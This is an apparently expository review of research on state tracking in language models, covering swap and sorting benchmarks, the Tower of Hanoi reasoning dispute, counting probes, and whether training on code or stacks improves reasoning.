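Guo, Wu and Yiu attribute the horizon to the transformer's attention mechanism. They argue that attention spreads more thinly as the text grows, so each step recovers the state less accurately. They don't attribute the horizon to a lack of capacity, since they estimate that a single layer of a network of GPT-4o's presumed size can hold about 18,400 bits, and the order of 16 numbers takes about 44. They measured attention spreading out as traces got longer, but by their calculation this accounts for only about 11% of the rise in errors that their model requires. They attribute the rest to a loss of attention on the relevant tokens, which they did not measure separately.

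Their main experimental evidence is that training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 correct solutions raised its accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points on problems that need more than 20 swaps. On problems of up to 10 swaps, accuracy rose by 6.2 points. One model and 5,000 examples are weak evidence for a claim about an architecture, as the researchers partly concede. By comparison, Li, Guo and Andreas used 900,000 sequences to teach their small models to combine rearrangements.

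Xin's experiment gives a stronger reason for doubt. Qwen3-14B, an ordinary transformer, solved nearly all problems with 24 swaps when it wrote the full state after each one. Guo, Wu and Yiu report that the horizons they measured grow roughly with the number of parameters to the power 0.16. They measured 20 steps for Llama 3.1 8B, so the accuracy of a model with 14 billion parameters should fall to 50% at about 22 steps.

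The two tasks differ in ways that favor Qwen3-14B. Xin's problems had four boxes instead of up to 16 numbers, and the prompt listed the swaps and included solved examples. Every line also labeled each box with its number. The sorting task used unlabeled lists of numbers, and its most common error was misplaced elements. But a large state and a free choice of moves can't fully explain the horizon. In another of the study's tasks, the model only had to follow given transitions among 4 to 16 states, and the horizons were similar, at 21 for Llama 3.1 8B and 29 for Qwen-2.5-72B.

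Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B. It solved 42% of Xin's 24-swap problems. If its error rate per swap was constant, its accuracy would fall to 50% at about 19 swaps, close to its horizon of 20 in the sorting task. This suggests the two tests were about equally hard for this model, though the agreement could be a coincidence. Qwen3-4B, with half as many parameters, solved 85% of Xin's problems. By the same calculation, its accuracy would fall to 50% at about 100 swaps.

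A smaller transformer thus seems able to follow sequences about five times as long on the same problems. The most likely reason is a difference in training, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed ceiling at 20 or 30 steps. The measured horizons still fairly describe how often those twelve models made mistakes under those prompts. Accuracy will also eventually fall as sequences get longer for any model that makes occasional errors, whatever its architecture.

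### When a program keeps the state

Lee's system from November 2026 divides the work differently from the sorting experiment. The language model reads the changes from the text, and a register outside the model only applies them, so the register can't solve the problem on its own.

This arrangement eliminates combination errors, so reading errors limit accuracy. In about 5,000 events, one of Lee's two small readers misread one event and the other misread two. Even at those rates, their chances of reading 1,000 events without a mistake are only about 82% and 67%. To get 99% of 1,000-event documents right, a reader could misread no more than about one event in 100,000.

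Lee's room-swap documents did not require a language model. All 15 had a fixed format, and a simple pattern-matching parser solved every one. This doesn't undermine the method, but demonstrating the need for a language model would take text that a simple pattern can't cover, such as the SCONE instructions "he moves back" and "repeat step 3". When a program handles the updates, state tracking again becomes a test of understanding instructions, as SCONE originally was.

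The same problem arises when a chatbot is allowed to write and run its own code. On any of the fixed formats in StateBench, a model that recognizes the task can write a short script that handles 64,000 swaps as well as 100, so accuracy should hardly fall with length. A high score then shows that the model understood the rules, wrote a correct parser and reported the result, which may be what matters to someone who only needs the right final state. But the score no longer measures how many dependent steps the model can carry out itself.

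Length can still matter if the updates are in the prompt rather than in a file the script can open. The model must then copy them into the code token by token, and a mistake in copying one of 1,000 swaps makes the answer wrong, just as a mistake in a written trace would. Two systems with the same code tool can therefore get different scores simply because one had the data in a file.

Yen and colleagues did not let models use code because many real situations are too loosely structured to hand over to a program. An agent following a long conversation about a shared project may not get a clean list of updates, and it may not identify the task as a tracking problem. A high score with code is therefore no evidence that the model would keep track in a conversation where it doesn't write a script.

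If a script computes the state, its source and output record the calculation exactly, whereas written reasoning steps may not reflect what happened inside the network. The model's final answer may still not depend on the script's output, but researchers can easily test this by changing the value the script returns and checking whether the answer changes to match.

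## Parts of reasoning the tasks leave out

A model could track a thousand swaps perfectly and still be poor at deciding which steps to take, because a state-update problem supplies nearly everything except the result. It names the boxes and their contents, lists the operations in order, and states what each one does. The solver also doesn't have to decide when to stop, because the work ends with the last operation listed.

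Suppose instead that a desk lamp won't light and someone has to find out why.

| | Box task | Faulty lamp |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as the state | the contents of the boxes | the solver decides which facts matter: the bulb, the fuse and the cord, but not the color of the shade |
| Which operations occur | the text lists them | the solver chooses what to test |
| Order | the text fixes it | the solver may start with the cheapest test or the likeliest cause |
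| Effects | exact | a new bulb helps only if the old one was at fault, and the new one may be dead too |
| When to stop | after the last operation | when the lamp lights, or when more tests aren't worth the trouble |

Fixing the lamp also requires search, since there are several possible causes, and backtracking, since the solver may have to return to a cause set aside earlier when a repair fails. The solver must also handle uncertainty. Suppose the probability that the bulb is at fault is 70%, the fuse 20% and the cord 10%. The solver tries a new bulb from an old box in which nine out of ten work, and the lamp stays dark. The lamp would stay dark 10% of the time if the old bulb was the problem, and always if the fuse or the cord was. The three causes now have weights of 0.07, 0.20 and 0.10, which rescale to 19%, 54% and 27%, so the fuse is now the most likely cause. This is also a state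 update, with probabilities as the state, but the solver had to supply the list of causes, the test and the numbers.

Some of the harder benchmarks add one of these demands. About 99% of the cup swaps in LEAPS are irrelevant to the question, and in Guo, Wu and Yiu's sorting task the model chooses its own swaps. In both tasks, it is still clear what each operation does.

### Planning and execution

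Sinha and colleagues define planning as deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying them out. To book a flight, for example, an assistant might plan to check each flight's times, baggage allowance and reviews, apply any discounts, and then choose. Their running-total task tests only execution, as does following a list of swaps.

They also measured how many steps thinking models from 2025 could execute in a single turn. GPT-5 managed more than 2,100, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432. Neither figure shows whether the models could have devised the plan. Most long tasks require both planning and execution, so a wrong final result doesn't show which one failed. The best-known dispute about reasoning in language models is largely about this ambiguity.

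### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of models trained to reason at length before answering. It concluded that such models fail to develop generalizable reasoning beyond a certain level of complexity. Its main example was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of n disks, with the largest at the bottom, from the first of three pegs to the third. The player moves one disk at a time and can't put a larger disk on a smaller one.

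Before the largest disk can move, the other n − 1 must be out of the way on the middle peg. They then have to move again, on top of the largest. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves, then

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1,

which gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

Shojaee and colleagues tested o3-mini and both thinking and non-thinking versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models on this puzzle and three others. They collected 25 answers per model at each puzzle size and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked each move. An answer counted as correct if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal, even if a shorter solution existed.

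On small puzzles, the models without thinking did at least as well as the thinking models. The thinking models did better at medium sizes, but in the Tower of Hanoi their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and soon fell to nearly zero. Around that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit.

Shojaee and colleagues also tested the models with a solution procedure in the prompt. Following a solution should take less work than finding one, yet accuracy collapsed at about the same problem size as before. They concluded that the models had trouble following logical steps as well as finding them.

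We can infer little from how sudden the collapse looks, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. A model that got each move right with probability 99.5%, and could not recover from a mistake, would solve 86% of puzzles with five disks, 53% with seven, 28% with eight and less than 1% with ten. A small, constant error rate would therefore look like a collapse. It would not explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes failed before move 50 with twelve disks but got past move 100 with ten, or why the models reasoned less on harder puzzles.

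The procedures the researchers put in the prompt for two of the puzzles also differed in how much they specified. The Tower of Hanoi procedure determines every move, though the model has to keep its place in a recursive routine. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers on a line trade sides by sliding or jumping forward. The procedure for that puzzle was to try the possible moves one after another and back up from dead ends. Following it requires search, so the Checker Jumping experiment doesn't test execution alone.

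A correct list of Tower of Hanoi moves doesn't prove that a model tracked the state of the puzzle. With three disks, the shortest solution moves disks 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2 and 1, and the shortest solutions for more disks extend this pattern. Each disk also always moves around the pegs in one direction. A solver can use these patterns to work out any move from its position in the list, without tracking where the other disks are.

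### Output limits and impossible crossings

Lawsen (2025) replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting Claude Opus with most of the writing. One objection was that some solutions are too long for the model to write out. At about 10 tokens per move, the solution for twelve disks takes about 41,000 tokens and the one for thirteen takes about 82,000, which is over the token limit. In a replication that Lawsen cites, a model stopped early and wrote, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

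This explains failures on the largest puzzles but not the collapse at eight disks, where the list takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed well before the limit and suggests that they misjudged how much room they had. Shojaee and colleagues dropped puzzles with more than twelve disks from a revised version of their paper and reported that in eight-disk solutions the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. These were real mistakes, because a model that only stops early leaves a correct but incomplete list.

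Lawsen's second objection is right. In the river-crossing puzzle, n actors and their n agents cross in a boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the original study included such puzzles and marked models as failing them. The revised version stops at five pairs. According to that version, most models already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 crossings, so the correction removes invalid items without reversing the result.

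Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models wrote correct programs nearly every time, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a precise success rate. The models may have recalled the program, since the puzzle is a standard programming exercise, but they evidently had access to the procedure. This, and the fact that supplying the procedure did not help, suggests that the models' main difficulty with the Tower of Hanoi was carrying out a known plan over hundreds of moves.

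Shojaee and colleagues answer that writing a program shows little about reasoning, and they compare a request to answer with one to a student asking to use software in an exam on integration by hand. The comparison is fair if the exam is meant to test work by hand. But a student who fails it because of slips in long calculations may still understand integration, and the paper's conclusion was about reasoning in general.

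### Later tests of the same puzzles

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) avoided the need for long outputs by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working in dialogue did worse, struggling from four disks onward. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to the goal. Output limits therefore can't fully explain the failures, and the looping looks more like a failure to keep to a plan than a failure to update positions.

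The river crossing results were very different once the team used only solvable puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably handled 100 pairs with a boat for four, but had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The longer puzzle is easy because a simple routine solves it. Two pairs cross, one pair returns, and this repeats until everyone is over. The routine takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs and never separates an actor from their agent. The smaller boat allows no such routine, so the solver has to search. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning a puzzle requires.

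Newer models solved harder puzzles in tests by Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (April 2026), reported in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. The tests covered six models and nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of all items and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%. At the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 still succeeded.

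Utsho and colleagues argue that genuine algorithmic reasoning would decline gradually and that an abrupt collapse points to pattern matching. But under their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi, in which the chance of solving a puzzle with n disks is the accuracy per move raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1, any solver that makes occasional mistakes would show a steep drop. They also count an answer as a "collapse" if the model gives no complete, readable solution within its token budget, so a collapse can reflect a failure to produce the output rather than a failure of reasoning. Four of the six models failed even the easiest Sudoku level, though all six solved the first three levels of the Rubik's Cube. Some of the Sudoku failures may well come from the required answer format.

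### Choosing a move or updating the board

An experiment can distinguish wrong moves from wrong resulting positions by scoring the two separately at each step. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) did this for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, requiring the model to write both the move and the position after it. The prompts supplied an optimal strategy, which for Checker Jumping was a direct rule for picking the next move.

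Most of o4-mini's errors in Hanoi were wrong moves, while most of its errors in Checker Jumping were wrong positions after a correct move. This refines the division between planning and execution, because a model that has a strategy still has to work out what the strategy requires in the current position. A box task skips that step by listing every operation, so state-update tasks test for the kind of error most common in Checker Jumping but not the kind most common in Hanoi.

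On the checkers board, o4-mini tended to drop one checker from a long row of red ones, and GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers, as the Hanoi disks already are, would help, but they did not test this. In Xin's pilot runs, small models failed when the boxes had no labels, which also suggests that labels help.

These errors also limit the voting method that Meyerson and colleagues used to solve the puzzle with 20 disks. When o4-mini made each Hanoi move in a separate call, its error rate was at most 8% on every step, so repeated votes could correct it. On a few Checker Jumping steps it was wrong more than half the time, and more votes couldn't correct those errors. With 12 checkers per side, voting on isolated steps solved 16% of puzzles. Pushkin and Abbé raised this to 56% by having the model predict eight steps ahead whenever its answers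 disagreed, and by also counting predictions made from the previous position. With this method, GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort solved 80% of puzzles with 17 checkers per side, each of which takes 323 moves.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the title *The Illusion of Thinking* suggests. Reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a few hundred dependent moves in text, even when they had a correct procedure. That is a weakness in any system that has to work without tools, but it doesn't show that the models could not find a plan, and the river-crossing results show that they sometimes failed on short problems for other reasons. The mathematical proofs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models produced in 2026, mentioned earlier, also count against the suggestion of a fundamental barrier to general reasoning, because nobody could have given the models the steps.

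Long tasks in which a model chooses its own steps remain difficult. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (October 2026) is a benchmark that gives models up to three hours to complete a task by typing commands into a computer. Even the strongest models struggled, though many systems made substantial partial progress on tasks they did not finish. In the first 40 steps of long runs, 50% of GPT-5.6 Sol's commands repeated an earlier one, compared with 28% for GPT-6 Astra. A repeated command may mean that the model lost track of what it had done, but it may also be a sensible second check. Unlike the score on a swap task, the benchmark's score alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

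### Actions that did not happen

A reader of ordinary text has to decide whether a sentence describes an update at all. If Emma picks up a book and later "does not place it on the shelf", she still has the book. In the terms used earlier, the second statement is the change that does nothing, so the update itself is trivial.

*Multi-Constraint State Tracking with Negation* (Sar, Puri and colleagues, 2026), a student workshop paper at the ACL conference, introduces a benchmark of about 100,000 questions built around negated actions. The stories take place in settings such as offices, hospitals and shops, and the harder ones add movement on a grid. On matched pairs of stories with and without negated actions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 72.4% to 49.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 71.8% to 48.1%. Three other models also lost 23 to 24 points.

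Sar and colleagues sorted 500 errors by hand and attributed 47% to models treating a negated action as if it had happened, compared with 11% of human errors. They also tried a prompt that told the model to leave the state unchanged after any action with "does not" or "did not". With this prompt, GPT-4o's overall accuracy was 59.3%, up only slightly from 58.1% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. If its errors had the same mix as the sample, fixing every misread negation would have added nearly 20 points. Either GPT-4o often failed to follow the instruction, or negation caused fewer of the errors than the classification suggests.

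All 14 models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so its scores are for a past generation. But a list of swaps can't detect this kind of mistake in any model, old or new, because every operation on the list takes place. The benchmark itself covers only the simplest negations. Sar and colleagues deliberately left out sentences like "He did not arrive on time", which implies that someone was absent at the start of a meeting. Such a sentence does change the state, but the reader has to infer how.

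### Short stories and human readers

*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* suggests that ordinary language can also make tracking easier for a model. Its short stories describe someone tidying a room, with one to four objects moving between drawers, bags and boxes.

The study recruited 48 people online and gave them 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. They named the right place 75.3% of the time and chose correctly between two options 79.3% of the time. Their accuracy at naming the place fell from 87.2% for one object that moved once to 65.0% for three objects with interleaved moves. The decline persisted after the researchers allowed for how recently the story had mentioned the object, so people seemed to have trouble with the number of things to follow, not just with remembering an early sentence.

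Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B stayed close to 100% on the same levels, and the 410-million-parameter Pythia model matched people on the two-option test. The claim that models exceed human performance holds for readers under these time limits, but the results are weaker evidence about what people can do when they try to get the answer right. In Sar and colleagues' study, which used a different procedure, people scored 86.7% on the hardest level, which had 12 to 25 actions per story. A model also has the whole text available when it answers, whereas a person reading under a time limit depends much more on memory.

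The small models' success is good evidence that a model can fail in the boxes format and still follow a simple story. It is weaker evidence that they can combine updates, because in the printed examples the last place given for an object is always the right answer. The study made both the wording and the updates easier, so its results don't show how much each change contributed. The gap between StateBench's text formats is cleaner evidence that artificial wording can hide an ability, at least the ability to look up values.

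### Why a narrow test is useful

The best argument for giving the model so much is that a failure then has few possible causes. Sar and colleagues make this argument in criticizing text adventure games as tests. A player has to understand the story, keep track of the world and choose good actions, so a lost game doesn't show which of these skills was weak. In their own benchmark, the model therefore reads a fixed list of actions and answers a question, without choosing any actions itself.

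A state-tracking test alongside the puzzle would have shortened the Hanoi dispute. A researcher could list the 255 correct moves for eight disks in the prompt and ask where every disk is after each move. A model that tracks the positions correctly but can't produce the moves itself has trouble choosing them. If it loses track of the positions, it would probably fail at the puzzle even with a good plan, unless it had memorized the pattern of moves.

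Pushkin and Abbé made a similar comparison for Checker Jumping. They had o4-mini choose a move, apply a given move, or do both, and took the most common of 32 answers each time. Accuracy on the combined task was close to accuracy on applying a given move, which showed that the model was limited by its ability to update the board. This result, unlike the overall success rate, gives developers a reason to change how the model writes down the board before trying to improve its strategy.

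## Whether the scores predict other abilities

People usually care about a state-tracking score because they take it as a sign of something broader, such as how well a model reasons or how long it can work unsupervised. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people take it to measure. According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), the idea comes from psychological testing, where traits such as personality can't be verified directly.

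Correlations between test scores provide one kind of evidence. Models that do well on a test of state tracking should also do well on other tests that need it. Their scores should correlate less with tests of other abilities, because a correlation with everything may reflect only that some models are better overall. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues that a set of benchmarks must meet both conditions before we can trust that it measures a general capability. Hou and colleagues found a correlation with function calling, but it didn't meet the second condition because single-step arithmetic predicted function calling at least as well. Training experiments provide another kind of evidence. If training on tracking tasks improves other reasoning, the two must share something, although it may be as simple as looking things up in a text.

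### Counting identical items

In the largest study of this kind, *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked models to count the identical items in a string, such as a row of the letter "a" separated by commas. The state is the count so far, and every item is the same update, adding one.

The researchers lengthened the string one item at a time and marked an answer right only if it was exactly correct. A model's counting capacity is the length beyond which it is usually wrong. To find it, they fitted one success rate above 50% to the shorter strings and one below 50% to the longer strings, and chose the dividing length that best fit all the answers. An isolated mistake on a short string therefore doesn't set the limit.

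They tested 205 models. Among the models whose limit they could establish, the median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627, although the test allowed up to 3,000. The median rose only 1.6-fold across release years, while the amount of text the models could accept grew about 80-fold. Accuracy typically stayed near 100% and then collapsed over a narrow range of lengths. Of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 47 errors past its limit, 32 were exactly 100 too low, as if it had lost the hundreds but kept the rest of the count.

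A model's counting limit depends on the symbols used. One leading model could count to 89 when commas separated the letters but only to 19 when section signs did. Dai and Fan tested 16 models on 11 combinations of item and separator. Differences between models accounted for 77% of the variance in the logarithm of the limit (95% interval 50% to 88%), and differences between symbols for 6%. This is decent evidence that the test measures a property of the model. But the 77% depends on the sample including very different models. Among six open models whose limits lay within a factor of three, the model accounted for 39% of the variance and the symbols for 30%.

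Reasoning before answering did not help overall. In 77 pairs that compared the same model with reasoning on and off, the median change in the limit was zero, though the typical pair used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Among five open models that could reason, the limit rose by 64% and 113% for two, stayed the same for two, and fell by 40% for one because it kept recounting after reaching a total until it ran out of tokens.

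### Why a written note helps with swaps but not with identical items

After the 37th swap in a list, a model can write down where every object is, then continue from that note because it can identify the 38th swap by its wording or position. If it writes "40 so far" partway through a row of identical letters, nothing in the text shows which letter is the 41st. Copying the letters with numbers beside them doesn't solve the problem, since the model still has to know when it has copied them all. The two models that Dai and Fan asked to reproduce the string exactly could do so only up to a few hundred items.

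In Serval's experiment, Qwen3-8B received the records one at a time and wrote the new count after each. It kept the count correct, so such landmarks evidently help.

Dai and Fan tested this explanation with a swap task, fixing their plan, predictions and analysis before running any model. Four colored objects start at locations A to D, a list of swaps follows, and the model has to say where one of the last two objects to move ended up, so chance accuracy is 25%. They defined tracking capacity the same way as the counting limit and measured it in 33 models, some with reasoning both on and off.

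| Model | Items counted, reasoning off | Items counted, reasoning on | Swaps tracked, reasoning off | Swaps tracked, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 | 97 | at least 300 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 580 | 620 | 131 | at least 328 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 364 | 364 | 46 | 46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 | 4 | about 300, very uncertain |
| GPT-5.2 | 113 | 152 | 4 | at least 700 |

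Reasoning increased the number of swaps that models could follow in 12 of the 13 models tested with and without it, by a median factor of 4.6. The number of items they could count rose by a factor of only 1.07. The size of the gain on swaps is uncertain because several models reached their output limit before they failed and others never settled into consistent failure. The direction matches the prediction, and the difference is striking in GPT-5.2, which followed at least 700 swaps but could count only 152 letters. Swaps are the harder kind of update in the four-level hierarchy, but for a model that can write out its steps, it evidently matters more whether the text gives it a way to keep track of its place.

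The test also included two controls. At and beyond their limits, models named the last swap correctly 89% of the time. When the prompt stated the final arrangement, they answered the location question correctly 96% of the time. Their tracking accuracy beyond the limit was 20%, so they could read the swaps and use a known state but failed to work the state out.

### Does counting measure the same thing as tracking?

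With reasoning off, models that could count further also tended to track more swaps. The rank correlation was 0.66 across 22 models (95% interval 0.28 to 0.90), and adjusting for general capability barely changed it. But the correlation depends heavily on which developers' models are included. It falls to 0.31 without Anthropic's five models, and OpenAI's models tracked four to seven swaps whether they could count to 25 or to 210.

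The Anthropic results may also include written steps. The prompt asked for a single number, but replies could be up to 8,192 tokens long, and the last number in a reply counted as the answer. If the Claude models wrote out some working, as Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 did in Hou and colleagues' test, their scores with reasoning off are not direct-answer scores. That could explain why Sonnet 4.5 tracked 46 swaps in both modes, and it would weaken the evidence that silent counting and silent tracking are related.

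Dai and Fan also examined the hidden states of six open models. They could read an approximate count from early layers even past the counting limit, where the model's answer was wrong. In three models, they then replaced the hidden states of the last 8 to 12 items with those from a string of a different length. When the string continued, the model often went on from the other string's count, while control edits changed nothing. The model's count matched exactly in 10 of 13 tries with gpt-oss-20b, but in only 45% of tries with Gemma 4 26B and 39% with gpt-oss-120b.

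They applied the same edit to Gemma 4 26B on histories of two swaps, copying in only the hidden states at the second swap from a history with a different first swap. The model's answers moved toward the other history's arrangement in 28% to 59% of questions, depending on the condition, compared with 13% to 39% for a control edit. The model still named the original first swap correctly every time. The hidden states at the second swap therefore seem to carry some of the result of the first, which Oh and Demberg's single-swap tests could not have shown.

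The finding is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the two tasks share a mechanism. It comes from one model, and the control edit also changed many answers. A transformer passes information forward through its hidden states in nearly every task, so editing the most recent hidden states could affect both tasks for that reason alone. When reasoning was turned on, the model reread the swaps and reversed the edit's effect in 38 of 39 cases.

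### The correlation with METR's task horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. Across the 24 models with all the necessary scores, counting capacity had a rank correlation of 0.83 with time horizon. The correlation was still 0.74 (95% interval 0.39 to 0.87) after Dai and Fan controlled for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one measure of general capability.

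They found this relation by screening 66 benchmarks, a search that will turn up some high correlations by chance, but the result survives a correction for this. Whether counting helps predict a new model's horizon is less clear. Adding it to the Epoch index improved predictions for developers left out of the fit, but resampling the models gave an interval for the improvement that ran from clearly negative to clearly positive. Model size could also explain the relation. Larger models count further, with a correlation of 0.69 among the 103 whose size is public, but most models with a METR score are proprietary, so nobody outside the companies can adjust for size.

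The relation can be loose for individual models. Claude Opus 4 could count to 627 and Opus 4.6 to 622, yet the horizon rose from 100 minutes for Opus 4 to 719 for Opus 4.6. Better counting therefore doesn't explain why the later model could complete tasks seven times as long. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max lost count after 43 items but had a horizon of 224 minutes.

The swap test was a worse predictor. Tracking capacity correlated with the horizon at 0.44 with reasoning off (14 models) and 0.39 with reasoning on (17 models). With so few models, neither correlation is clearly different from zero. This comparison is the more relevant one for predicting a model's performance on long tasks from its swap score.

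Dai and Fan write that they have not shown counting to be necessary or sufficient for long tasks, and they call the idea of a shared capacity a hypothesis. Apart from the edits to hidden states, their only experimental support is a test in which models counted while carrying out a second task. In each of two models, the second task lowered the counting limit more than the controls did for one kind of task. Dai and Fan also point out that agents normally keep notes, so it is unclear why a silent ability should matter to them. They suggest that an agent has to take in its notes again at every step, so the silent ability would limit how many notes it can use.

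### Training on code

*Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) tested Kim and Schuster's suggestion that training on code improves tracking. It compared pairs of open models, such as Llama 2 and Code Llama, in which the second model was the first with further training on code.

On boxes that at least one operation had affected, the code versions of Llama 2 13B, Llama 2 70B and DeepSeek 7B consistently did better than the base versions. The gains were small for Llama 2 7B and Gemma. Further training on mathematics barely helped. For example, it raised Code Llama 34B's score from 45.5% to 47.9%. The researchers note that this comparison isn't quite fair, since one of the math collections was about a hundredth the size of Code Llama's code data.

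The models in these pairs are now old, but the design was sound, and the finding about code is fairly convincing for the boxes format. It is less certain that code improved tracking in general. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* points out that the boxes format resembles a program. Code may therefore have taught the models to handle that kind of text. The small model that matched people on that study's simpler stories had no special training on code.

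Code can help with other reasoning too. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) fine-tuned 14 base models on code, ordinary language or a mixture. Training on code or the mixture gave the best results on 64% of the natural-language tasks and 86% of the math and code-understanding tasks. But *Not All Code Is Equal* (2026) sorted code by complexity and found that a model could improve a lot after training on one subset and get slightly worse after training on another of the same size. The effect did not rise or fall steadily with complexity.

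Even if training on code improves both tracking and reasoning, the better tracking may not explain the better reasoning. Code also contains arithmetic, logic and careful planning, any of which could explain it. Training on records of a program's variables as it runs comes closer to isolating tracking. *Chain of Execution Supervision Promotes General Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) took this approach, using step-by-step accounts of execution in ordinary language. *Debugging code world models* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which such training had mixed benefits across model families. In that study, the records could be more useful to a model while it solved a problem than as training material.

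### Warm-up training on stacks

*Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to a direct test. Before training small language models (135 or 360 million parameters) on ordinary text, the researchers trained them to track a stack, a list in which each removal takes away the newest item. After push A, push B, pop, push C, for example, the stack holds A and C. Stack tracking made up about 1% of the training data. After the training on ordinary text, each model learned to answer questions from one of three collections.

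The warm-up raised scores by up to 3.9 points on a 100-point measure of how closely the words of an answer match the correct one. Scores improved on questions that form a chain, such as where the director of a film was born, which requires finding the director first. They did not consistently improve on questions that compare two separate facts, such as which of two films is older. In another test, an even smaller network had to follow chains of up to four links between pairs listed in random order. With the warm-up, it answered almost perfectly, while the version without it still failed on four links.

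Practice at tracking a state can't be enough to produce this apparent transfer to multi-step reasoning. Shinnick and colleagues also tried a warm-up with a queue, where each removal takes away the oldest item, using exactly the same sequences of operations. A queue has a changing state just as a stack does, but models with this warm-up did worse on the questions than models with none.

The two tasks require different computations. The final contents of a queue are always the most recently pushed items, as many as there were pushes minus pops (two in the example, B and C), so a model can solve the task by counting and copying. For a stack, the model has to match each pop with the push it cancels, which may be far back in the text. This practice in linking distant positions may explain the transfer.

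Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, offer evidence for such an explanation. They tried warm-ups on larger models, with up to 7 billion parameters, mostly using strings of interleaved brackets. The average score on ten benchmarks rose by at least 0.6 points in 9 of 12 combinations of model size and training text. Only warm-ups that made models better at retrieving something from far back in a text led to these gains. The researchers did not test the stack task, so the reason it worked is still uncertain. Earlier, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, found that practice with brackets raised a small model's accuracy from 10% to 98% at finding one value among 30, while other warm-ups helped with other skills, such as addition.

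The timing of the stack warm-up also mattered. When it came after the training on ordinary text, it gave no benefit on the question collections and made the model worse on the four-link problems. These results give little reason to expect that training a finished model on swaps would improve its reasoning, although these networks are far smaller than any current commercial model.

Training on other synthetic problems can still help existing models. Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, trained Qwen3 models to pick the next step of a proof, which requires searching ahead for a path to the goal. Models that began with short searches and moved on to longer ones did better on 11 reasoning benchmarks than models that met the full range from the start. Both groups trained on the synthetic proofs, so the comparison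 shows the value of the ordering more than of the proofs. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on logic problems. After similar amounts of training, their average score on real-world benchmarks rose by 2.3 points with the simplest logic and 6.3 with the richest. Both studies taught models to find a path through many possible steps, which following a list of swaps doesn't require.

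### Hard proofs and easy mistakes

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The same month, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reported that leading commercial models scored near zero on StateBench's hardest items. AI seems able to excel at mathematical reasoning while failing at tracking, which suggests that the two are separate abilities.

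Psychologists call this pattern a dissociation, and it is good evidence only when the same person shows both results. Here the models and the settings were different. Alpöge guided the work on the proof, and Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof, could catch mistakes. The StateBench models had to give the final state of a very long list, under reasoning limits that the paper doesn't report. Lean can also keep a record of what remains to be proved, and nobody has shown that the model behind the proof had to track anything that long without such a record, or that it would fail the StateBench items.

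The pattern-matching program that solved all of Lee's room-swap documents processed 1,000 events in about a quarter of a millisecond, and it can do nothing else. Perfect tracking therefore doesn't require general reasoning. It is much harder to test whether general reasoning requires good tracking, because a capable system can write notes or use a program to track the state.

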